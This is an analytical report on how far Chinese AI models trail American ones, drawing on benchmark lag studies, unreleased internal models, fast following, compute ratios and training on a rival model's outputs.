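Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that the gap is closing. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading closed model. They describe this catch-up time as halving with each era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Kimi K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on their combined measure.

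The halving depends on which model starts the current era. If it is GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, catching up took 6 months, less than a third below the earlier 8.5 months. By the time a lab matches the first model of an era, the leader has usually released better ones. They still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for their own work, partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

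Epoch AI's index provides the best evidence for a steady gap. It shows Chinese models trailing US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026, and by six months from January to August 2026. Because the index averages many skills, it can miss a change in one of them, though such a change wouldn't be enough to show that the overall gap has closed or widened.

Ihle and colleagues' results support the view that the gap is widening. Their public and private benchmarks have no tests in common, yet on both sets the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. After recent releases, the best Chinese model also fell further behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, from 3 points in July to 18 in late November, though a change in the index's method explains part of the increase. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months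 as restrictions on chips and distillation take effect.

The two studies disagree partly because they treat one model, R1, differently. Ihle and colleagues count R1 as matching o1-preview on several tests, after a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points short of o1 on their own measure, so they don't count a match until DeepSeek's improved version of May 2025, after a lag of 8.5 months. The lag has grown since early 2025 if it was 4.3 months then, but has shrunk if it was 8.5.

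UK AISI's figures show how the gap can narrow in time while widening in ability. The lag in cyber fell, but GLM-5.2 matched only American models that came out before the large jump in ability that UK AISI saw in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

The gap has not closed for AI in general, though K3 led in a few areas at its launch. The lag in months was fairly steady until the summer of 2026. Since then the difference in ability between the best released models has probably grown, and only new Chinese releases will show whether the lag in months grows too.

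### What more testing could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and further tests could help settle them. To measure how much training towards known tests raises models' scores, researchers could write new, secret questions closely matching those in a public benchmark, confirm with human test-takers that they are equally hard, and see how far each model's score falls. Running Chinese models from their official weights, as Artificial Analysis does for its reference copies, would show how much poor hosting has lowered their scores. Repeating UK AISI's tests on each new open-weight model would show when one reaches the level of Mythos Preview.

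Other disagreements are about what to measure, and more data won't resolve them. K3 can rank first at building web pages and be more than seven months behind in mathematics, and no test can determine how much each should count in an overall figure. Nor can a test determine whether to give models equal tokens or equal money, or whether to leave their safeguards on. Someone choosing a model for a small business should probably compare products at equal cost, with safeguards on. A government that wants to know how soon a model with a dangerous ability will be free to download should compare the most that each model can do, with safeguards off and a large token budget.

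## Unreleased models

Benchmark comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. But developers use new models themselves before they sell them, so the most capable model in either country may be one that nobody outside its company has tried. The released frontier is the best models that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the best models that developers have, released or not.

The time companies spend using a model internally before release varies a lot. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). For GPT-5, the only public figure is the three weeks METR had to test it before release, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Companies use this time for safety testing and refinement. They also have a commercial motive to delay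 release, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private tool than as a product competitors can buy. Keeping a model private also stops rivals from training on its outputs.

### Correcting the gap for time spent in-house

A gap calculated from release dates is right only if both sides wait equally long before releasing. Let $h_L$ be the time the leader kept a model before release, and $h_F$ the time the follower kept the model that matched it. Then

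$$\text{internal gap} = \text{released gap} + h_L - h_F$$

Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the American model just above it on the ECI. How long each lab waited to release its finished model isn't public, so the waiting times here are invented. If OpenAI had waited six weeks and Moonshot two weeks, the gap between the completion dates would be 5.3 months. With waits of three weeks for OpenAI and two months for Moonshot, it would be 3.1 months.

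A strong unreleased American model, like any other American advance, immediately widens the score gap but doesn't change the backward-looking gap until a Chinese model nearly matches it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The dates for Mythos Preview are unusually well documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates staff access to an early version to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the model was announced on 7 April. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it spent 24 hours testing for this before allowing wide internal use. It had never done such a check before.

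Mythos Preview was only ever available to selected partners. The nearest equivalent on general sale is Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's underlying model scored 161.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The margins of error overlap, so the two are roughly equal. The US export order then took Fable 5 offline until 1 July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

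Using scaling01's forecast that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's score on 7 March 2027, the lag would be:

| Counted from | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Staff get an early version | 12.4 months |
| 7 April 2026 | Announcement and access for partners | 11.0 months |
| 9 June 2026 | General release of Fable 5 | 8.9 months |
| 1 July 2026 | Return of Fable 5 | 8.2 months |

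The choice of starting date changes the answer by more than four months. Scaling01 counts from 7 April, partly because nobody knows when the other companies' models were available internally. This is sensible because using a February date for Anthropic and release dates for everyone else would make Anthropic look too far ahead. The February date is better for judging how advanced American research was, but the version Anthropic later announced may not have been ready until some weeks afterwards.

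The end date has the same problem, because the forecast is based on a trend in Chinese launch dates and so predicts a launch. If the Chinese developer's staff also had their model six weeks before launch, the lag between the dates when each developer's staff got access would again be 11 months.

For hacking, even the June and July dates are wrong. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and in November Anthropic still offered the unrestricted version only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A Chinese company could therefore publish a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability before Anthropic offers that ability to the public. Measured from Anthropic's general release, the Chinese lag would be negative, even if the Chinese company had taken a year longer to develop it.

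### What American companies keep back

In September 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it published many more results from the same model, which it was still preparing for release, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI therefore had this model for at least four weeks while customers couldn't use it. The October collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, in fields including number theory and theoretical computer science. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

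In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On the second try, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

Discoveries like these don't always require an unreleased model, because they also depend on how much compute people use and which problems they try. Meta said its Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, ETV Bharat noted. After an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, Anthropic staff said Mythos could do it too, according to The Decoder. So that result wasn't good evidence that OpenAI had a better model than Mythos, though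 the public couldn't use either one at the time. Heavy compute use is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's October results, because the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Testers with direct access can provide better evidence. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May, two to three months after the tests. Some documented models, such as Mythos Preview, weren't available to the public. If the summary is accurate, the companies may have been a couple of months ahead of what outsiders knew about, but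 probably not half a year.

Government policy has also delayed releases. According to mtslive's *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved, at the government's request. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and presumed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had finished training. Both models came out later in the year, which fits the suspicion but doesn't show when their training ended.

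### How Chinese companies release models

Chinese developers publish very little about how long they hold finished models before release, but their fast release schedules suggest the wait is usually short. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 62 days after GLM-5.2, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. Both new models are essentially their predecessors with more post-training. If that work began around the time of the earlier launch, it took up part of those two or three months, so the companies can't have held the finished models for long. But they could have started earlier, in which case the wait could have been longer.

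The better-known delays are between launch and the publication of the weights, and last up to two weeks for these models. They postpone downloads, but testers can use the company's own service from launch. Scaling01 believes that American companies test much more thoroughly before release, and guesses that this could add another month to the gap.

Some Chinese flagship models are closed. Alibaba, for example, has usually not released the weights of its Max models. Testers can still pay to use such models, so they are part of the released frontier, and a comparison that covers only open-weight models may make China look further behind than it is.

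The known unreleased Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek's R2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5, ran into trouble or delay and don't suggest a secret lead. DeepSeek may have a motive for keeping a good model private, since Liang reportedly wants each model to help build the next. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thinks China may well have excellent private models and calls it "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume theirs are best, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). His warning is fair, because outsiders can see so little, but it isn't evidence that such models exist.

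### Is the real gap larger than the measured one?

The argument that it is larger has three premises:

1. American companies have finished models that are better than the ones they sell.
2. They keep models back for longer than Chinese companies do.
3. Published gaps mostly use release dates.

The third premise is true, and the first is true at least some of the time. The argument also needs the second, because if American and Chinese developers waited equally long to release their models, the delays wouldn't change the measured gap. Fast Chinese releases and American delays over safety and government approval support the second premise. Chinese developers also have less compute, which makes it harder to train a secret model far ahead of the ones they sell, and companies like Moonshot need impressive releases to attract customers. A state project might not have that commercial motive, and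 outsiders would have little chance of detecting such a project.

The second premise is probably true, but the correction is likely to be small. If American companies typically wait six weeks to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait two, a measured gap of six months becomes seven. The correction would reach several months only if American companies waited as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The effect on the score gap could be larger, because six weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace adds about 1.6 points on the ECI, but a private model that is a big advance on its predecessor could be much further ahead than that.

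The correction could grow if companies become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, as Delaney and colleagues expect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. But higher productivity doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, and Anthropic judged in June that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace. If American companies started keeping their best models for themselves, the measured gap would shrink even if Chinese developers made no extra progress.

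### Disclosures that would help

Developers would help most by disclosing when they finished training each model, or at least when their staff began using it. Anthropic has published the second date for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has disclosed something similar for GPT-4, a figure of six months. Companies may not want to reveal a new model before they are ready to sell it, but a date published months later would be just as useful for measuring past gaps.

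Existing rules don't clearly require such dates. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks, by default every three months. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must describe how they use their models, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what to disclose about internal deployments. They propose that developers report how internal models relate to public ones, what share of inference compute the internal models use, and how those models score on two coding and AI research benchmarks. Developers would report the scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could reveal companies' plans and push competitors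 to go faster, so developers would give the sensitive details only to regulators or auditors.

Internal capability indexes could show how far a company's private models are ahead. Anthropic's version of the ECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and Anthropic publishes some of the scores when it announces a model. It warns that these scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because few models and tests appear in both datasets. Anthropic could still plot its own models by the date staff first used them, and add Chinese models scored on the same private tests.

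Giving independent testers access to unreleased models would reduce the need to trust the companies' own figures. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview before announcing it, and Delaney and Acharya suggest that CAISI should test models even earlier in development. METR's exercise in early 2026 went further than most, but any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and all of them could redact private information.

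Chinese developers are missing from these arrangements. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its trial risk assessments. It tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Even full disclosure by American companies would therefore supply only $h_L$, but estimating the internal gap also requires $h_F$.

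A Chinese developer that publishes its weights could easily show how long it held a model before release. On the day it finished the model, it could post a hash of the file, which reveals nothing about the model's abilities. When the weights came out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the same file had existed on the earlier date. This would work only for models that the company eventually published.

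## Evidence of fast following

Chinese models have usually arrived some months after American models of similar ability, whichever date one counts from. One explanation is fast following, which means reaching each advance soon after a leader has shown that it is possible. Some observers use the term for China's whole AI strategy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider to meet less wind and save energy.

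### What fast following predicts

Calling a lab a fast follower partly means claiming that it would have taken longer without the leader's example. If a lab finishes four months after the leader, but the leader's example didn't speed it up, it made the discovery independently, just later. Parity and overtaking describe only where labs stand relative to each other, however they got there. A fast follower could draw level if the leader stopped for long enough. To overtake the leader in general ability, it would have to do something that nobody had yet shown to be possible, and it would then have no leader to follow.

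| If Chinese labs are fast followers, one would expect | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|
| A short, fairly steady lag after each advance | Long waits after some advances, or Chinese progress that continues unchanged when American progress stops |
| Lower development costs, because the follower skips many failed experiments | Research spending close to the leader's |
| Methods similar to the leader's | The same abilities reached by a different route |
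| Few firsts | American labs repeatedly copying abilities that appeared first in China |

The lag should be steady because following gets harder as the gap closes. A lab one month behind has hardly any proven ideas to choose from, compared with two years' worth for a lab two years behind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

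### DeepSeek's R1 after OpenAI's o1

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed what the model could do and named the method, reinforcement learning, but kept the training details secret. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, and R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had shown an early version in November, ten weeks after o1-preview, so some of the work had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement.

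R1 also seems to have taken much less compute to train than o1. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates R1's training compute at $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and o1's at $4 \times 10^{25}$. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little compute.

The two dollar figures reported for DeepSeek are less useful, because neither is the cost of following o1. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the $6 million in early reports. The $6 million covers one final training run, and most of the $1.6 billion is for chips that DeepSeek could use again.

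The lag was longer for the full version of o1, which came out in December 2024. It scores 142.67 on the ECI, compared with 139.33 for R1. (These scores come from two editions of the index, but o3's score differs by only 0.3 points between them.) DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 reached 141.75, within a point of o1. In July, seven to eight months after o1's release, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking clearly passed it with a score of 145.26.

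The wait was longer still on hard coding tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models had still not matched o1's advance on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's method quickly, but Chinese developers took longer to match the results OpenAI got from it.

American companies follow each other too. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is right, the fastest follower was Anthropic, another American lab with far more compute than DeepSeek.

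### AlphaFold 2

Academics came close to reproducing the results of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 with even less information. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, in late 2020. Outsiders knew its broad design, in which a single network predicted the finished shape from data on related proteins, using attention (a way for a network to weigh different parts of its input) and a component that treats rotated molecules consistently. They didn't know the exact architecture, the quantity that training minimised or DeepMind's training innovations.

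Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold. The journal papers on RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 both came out on 15 July 2021, so the team could not have worked from DeepMind's paper. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, according to figures Ho read off a chart. The gap of about ten points is too large to count as replication under Cottier's 2% rule, but the result is remarkable for a team that had to guess so much.

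It is uncertain whether RoseTTAFold took less compute to train than AlphaFold 2, the model it followed. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. The team trained it on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, and Ho's figure fits those chips' ordinary 16-bit speed at 30% utilisation. But the V100 also has matrix units that are about four times as fast. If the team used those at the same utilisation, the total would be about $5.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, nearly twice AlphaFold 2's.

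Ho calls this a "four-minute mile" effect because several runners broke that barrier soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. Once a rival knows that something works, it knows the effort is worth making. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, made a similar point at a Beijing summit in January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that Chinese labs can usually work out within months how to do something "proven doable", but hesitate over problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether any approach will succeed.

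### Techniques that began in Chinese labs

Chinese labs have also invented methods of their own. DeepSeek published GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and later used it to train R1. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm has to judge whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. A common approach trains a second model to predict the expected score, which takes extra compute and memory. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

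$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If one of four attempts is right and earns 1 point, and the others earn 0, the right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a language model uses when it is running. Models store a set of numbers for every earlier token so that they can refer back to it as they write, and in a long conversation these numbers take up a lot of a chip's memory. MLA stores them in compressed form.

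Moonshot has worked on both training and architecture. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told the same summit that the Muon algorithm had doubled how much Moonshot's models learned from each token, and that another technique, QK-Clip, had kept the training of Kimi K2 stable. Moonshot's Kimi Linear changes the attention mechanism. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much of this work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Yang reported that Kimi Linear was 6 to 10 times as fast as ordinary attention and did better on long tasks. Brookings noted that Moonshot has also built 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less computing power, into the training process to make a reasoning model that runs in that format.

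These advances suggest that Chinese labs do more than copy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes some Chinese architectural and training advances as industry standards. But Chinese labs published them, so American companies could use them at once. Outsiders can rarely tell how much American companies have used them, because American labs seldom describe their best models' designs. Ideas have travelled in both directions. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the US, introduced the Muon optimizer, and Moonshot helped make it work at large scale.

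Most of these inventions provide similar capabilities with less compute or memory. The advances that introduced new capabilities, such as modern language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Chinese labs therefore have a fair number of firsts in method but very few in general capability. This record is consistent with fast following only if "few firsts" means few firsts in capability.

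The two countries' methods may also diverge. The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* reports that Chinese labs are designing new architectures to suit chips from Huawei and Alibaba, and that MiniMax's M4 includes such a design.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In the same April 2026 essay, Ho asked whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A poorer lab could make up for having less compute by inventing better methods faster than the leader, by copying the leader's innovations, or by using the leader's models to improve its own.

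Ho's main premise is that each of these has to help the poorer lab much more than the richer one. A lab's effective compute is its compute multiplied by its efficiency. If a new algorithm triples both labs' efficiency, a tenfold gap in effective compute stays tenfold, but if it triples only the poorer lab's efficiency, the gap falls to about 3.3-fold.

Of the three, only out-inventing the leader could by itself put a poorer lab ahead. Scarcity gives such a lab a reason to try unusual ideas, while a company with an enormous training run may stick to what it knows will work. Ho still expects richer labs to innovate faster, because most of their compute goes to experiments, some innovations give bigger gains at larger scale, and they can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Qian puts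 pay at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of the American level. He also notes that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

Followers can do less research by copying the leader's innovations, which spread through papers, gossip and job changes. Ho doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap, because richer labs can copy too, especially from open models. Followers also need time to train their models. If a follower learned everything about a new model on release day and then needed three months for a training run, the leader would have had three more months to make progress. R1 was quicker partly because DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it was already building. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

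This verdict may be a little harsh, because followers can save money by waiting. Leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, but ChinaTalk points out that sellers often offer the same products more widely and much more cheaply some months later. A follower can buy them then and spend the savings on compute, while the leader would have to give up its lead to get the same discount.

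Ho thinks using the leader's models is the most promising approach. It could plausibly shrink a tenfold gap by several times, but Ho weakly guesses that it doesn't close the gap. Ho concludes that poorer labs probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

### What a steady lag can show

Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a cycle of copying American models' outputs and then releasing a model explains this steady lag better than independent innovation does.

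But two countries that never copied each other could also have a steady lag. Suppose capability depends on effective compute, both sides' effective compute grows by the same factor $g$ each year, and the leader always has $r$ times as much as the follower. The follower's lag in months is then constant:

$$\text{lag} = 12 \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, and that this alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Those two numbers imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Other estimates of $r$ then give quite different lags:

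| Comparison | US advantage in compute | Expected lag without copying |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 5 times | 7.5 months |
| The gap in Ho's analysis | 10 times | 10.8 months |
| Top labs (Institute for Progress) | 16 times | 13 months |

Epoch AI's average measured lag is seven months. If the compute ratio between the countries is the right one, unequal compute explains the whole lag and leaves almost nothing for copying to explain. If the ratio between the top labs is right, something has cut the expected lag by nearly half. The lab ratio seems better because companies build the models, but it depends on which Chinese companies one includes, since Alibaba can spend much more than Zhipu. The 13-fold growth also includes better algorithms, some of which spread between labs, so even this "no copying" calculation probably includes some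 following.

The other assumption, that both sides scale at similar rates, doesn't fit the older data. Until January 2025, training compute grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in China and 4.8 elsewhere. By the same calculation, that difference should have added about 2.4 months to the lag every year, but the measured lag hasn't risen like that. Something must have offset the slower growth, perhaps copying or faster gains in efficiency. Using only the largest model on each side, Epoch AI gets growth of 3.1 times a year in China and 4.2 elsewhere, which would add only about 1.4 months a year. Ho also guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute hasn't changed much.

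How Chinese labs respond when the American frontier changes direction is better evidence of fast following than a steady lag. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, the American frontier began to rise more than twice as fast on the ECI. DeepSeek moved to reasoning models within months, and other Chinese labs soon did the same. Labs working in complete isolation would have had no reason to make that change so soon after OpenAI. However, DeepSeek had already developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so o1 may have sped up a project that DeepSeek would have pursued anyway.

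The opposite experiment, in which the leader slows down, hasn't happened since. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and training on the outputs of American models. Chinese labs would keep going and catch up if most of their capability is homegrown, but would slow down too if most of it comes from the US.

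### Will China overtake, keep pace or fall behind?

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February and that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, the trend lines never crossed. The Artificial Analysis projection already looks doubtful because the American lead on that index grew in the autumn, though a change in the index's method explains part of the growth. Scaling01 suggested that Chinese scores had been rising faster partly because followers can learn from frontier models which direction to take. If so, Chinese progress should slow as the models approach the frontier.

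At the January summit, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was quite high. Yao's main reason was that China quickly replicates whatever others discover and often improves on it. That is mostly a reason to expect China to stay close to the leader, and Yao acknowledged that leading a new paradigm might be the core problem still to solve. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the probability at 20% and called even that very optimistic. Lin estimated that the US has 10 to 100 times as much compute and puts a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while Alibaba uses most of its compute to serve customers.

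The better argument that China could overtake the US is that it has time and could pool its resources. The AI Futures Project thinks that with mediocre enforcement of American chip controls, China may make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI hasn't transformed AI research by then. China could also combine its scattered chips in one national project, while American chips are divided among companies.

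People also cite China's engineers, electricity and data as advantages. Qian replies that cheap power can't replace missing chips, and that Chinese and American labs pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. The AI Futures Project argues that having two to four times as many human researchers would barely matter. In its own model of future research, AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000 but speeds up progress only 25 times, because experiments still need compute. But if speed rises as a fixed power of the workforce, the same numbers imply that two to four times as many researchers would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because the AI researchers in the model are all as good as the best humans, but it needn't be negligible.

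In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, China stays three to six months behind the US through 2028. The project expects secrets to keep leaking in both directions, because companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and learn from using each other's models. Ho is less specific, but thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, told the January summit that "our gap might still be widening". Tang gave no measurement, and was warning Chinese developers not to take too much comfort from their success with open models, since most American models are closed. By June, Tang was more confident, and told Elon Musk that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Scaling01's trends for Moonshot and Z.ai point to about the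 same date, though the trend for China as a whole does not.

Bloomberg Intelligence, whose series had shown the gap narrowing, now expects it to widen in 2027 because of November's chip restrictions, The Straits Times reported. Tencent has already said its model training will slow.

AI-assisted research could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same, because the leaders have better models to do the research and more chips to run them on. In April, Ho thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing". In September, Ho's colleague JS Denain told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published wasn't very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. Denain gave some weight to OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of its coding tool, which showed spending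 doubling every month. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the concern more pressing.

Chinese labs can also use AI in their research, including any American models they can access. They would lose the most if American companies kept their best models for internal research, because a follower can't start work on an advance it doesn't know about.

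## Training on a rival's outputs

Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is what people usually mean by distillation when they argue about the gap. Three US security agencies call it the core of how Chinese firms develop AI, while some engineers who use the technique think it matters much less. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies collected American models' outputs on a huge scale, but the evidence on how much this improved their models is much weaker.

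### How distillation works

In the strict sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Suppose a text ends with "the fever is probably due to", and the teacher gives influenza 70%, malaria 25% and everything else 5%. Training adjusts the student to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

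where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. In the looser sense, the student sees only the token that the teacher actually wrote, $v^*$, and the formula shrinks to $L = -\log p_{\text{student}}(v^*)$. A single example shows the strict student that malaria is a serious possibility. The other student will usually see only "influenza". It would take about 290 answers to the same question to pin down that 25% to within 5 percentage points.

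Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese labs therefore can't distil Claude or GPT in the strict sense. They have to train on the models' written answers instead. American companies could strictly distil Kimi or DeepSeek, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities.

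A stronger model can also act as a judge. The student makes its own attempts at a task, the judge grades them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning uses the grades as rewards. The student gets no text to copy, so a judge can't help with a task that the student always fails completely. But the student may end up better than the judge, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Labs also use strong models for tasks such as cleaning data and creating practice problems.

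Training on a rival's outputs passes on the teacher model's behaviour, but not its weights, architecture or training data, as Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) notes. It also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start". The big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

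A cold start can still save a lot of compute. With a method like GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success. If distilled examples raise the success rate to one in 10, that chance rises to 81%. American firms now spend more than half their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times, so it is valuable to skip the early stage of training, when most attempts fail.

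### How much it helps

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 into several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI gives these scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of hard science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
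| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME, and the smallest reached 36%. The loss looks smaller on MATH because R1 scored near full marks, but the smallest student made six times as many errors as R1. On GPQA, the smallest student scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

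These falls partly reflect the students' size, so they don't show how much each student gained. Hindustan Times reports a before-and-after comparison for one small model, which went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. Epoch AI describes the R1 experiment as strict distillation, but DeepSeek trained the students on written examples, so the experiment is better evidence than strict distillation would be of what a lab could do with a closed model's answers.

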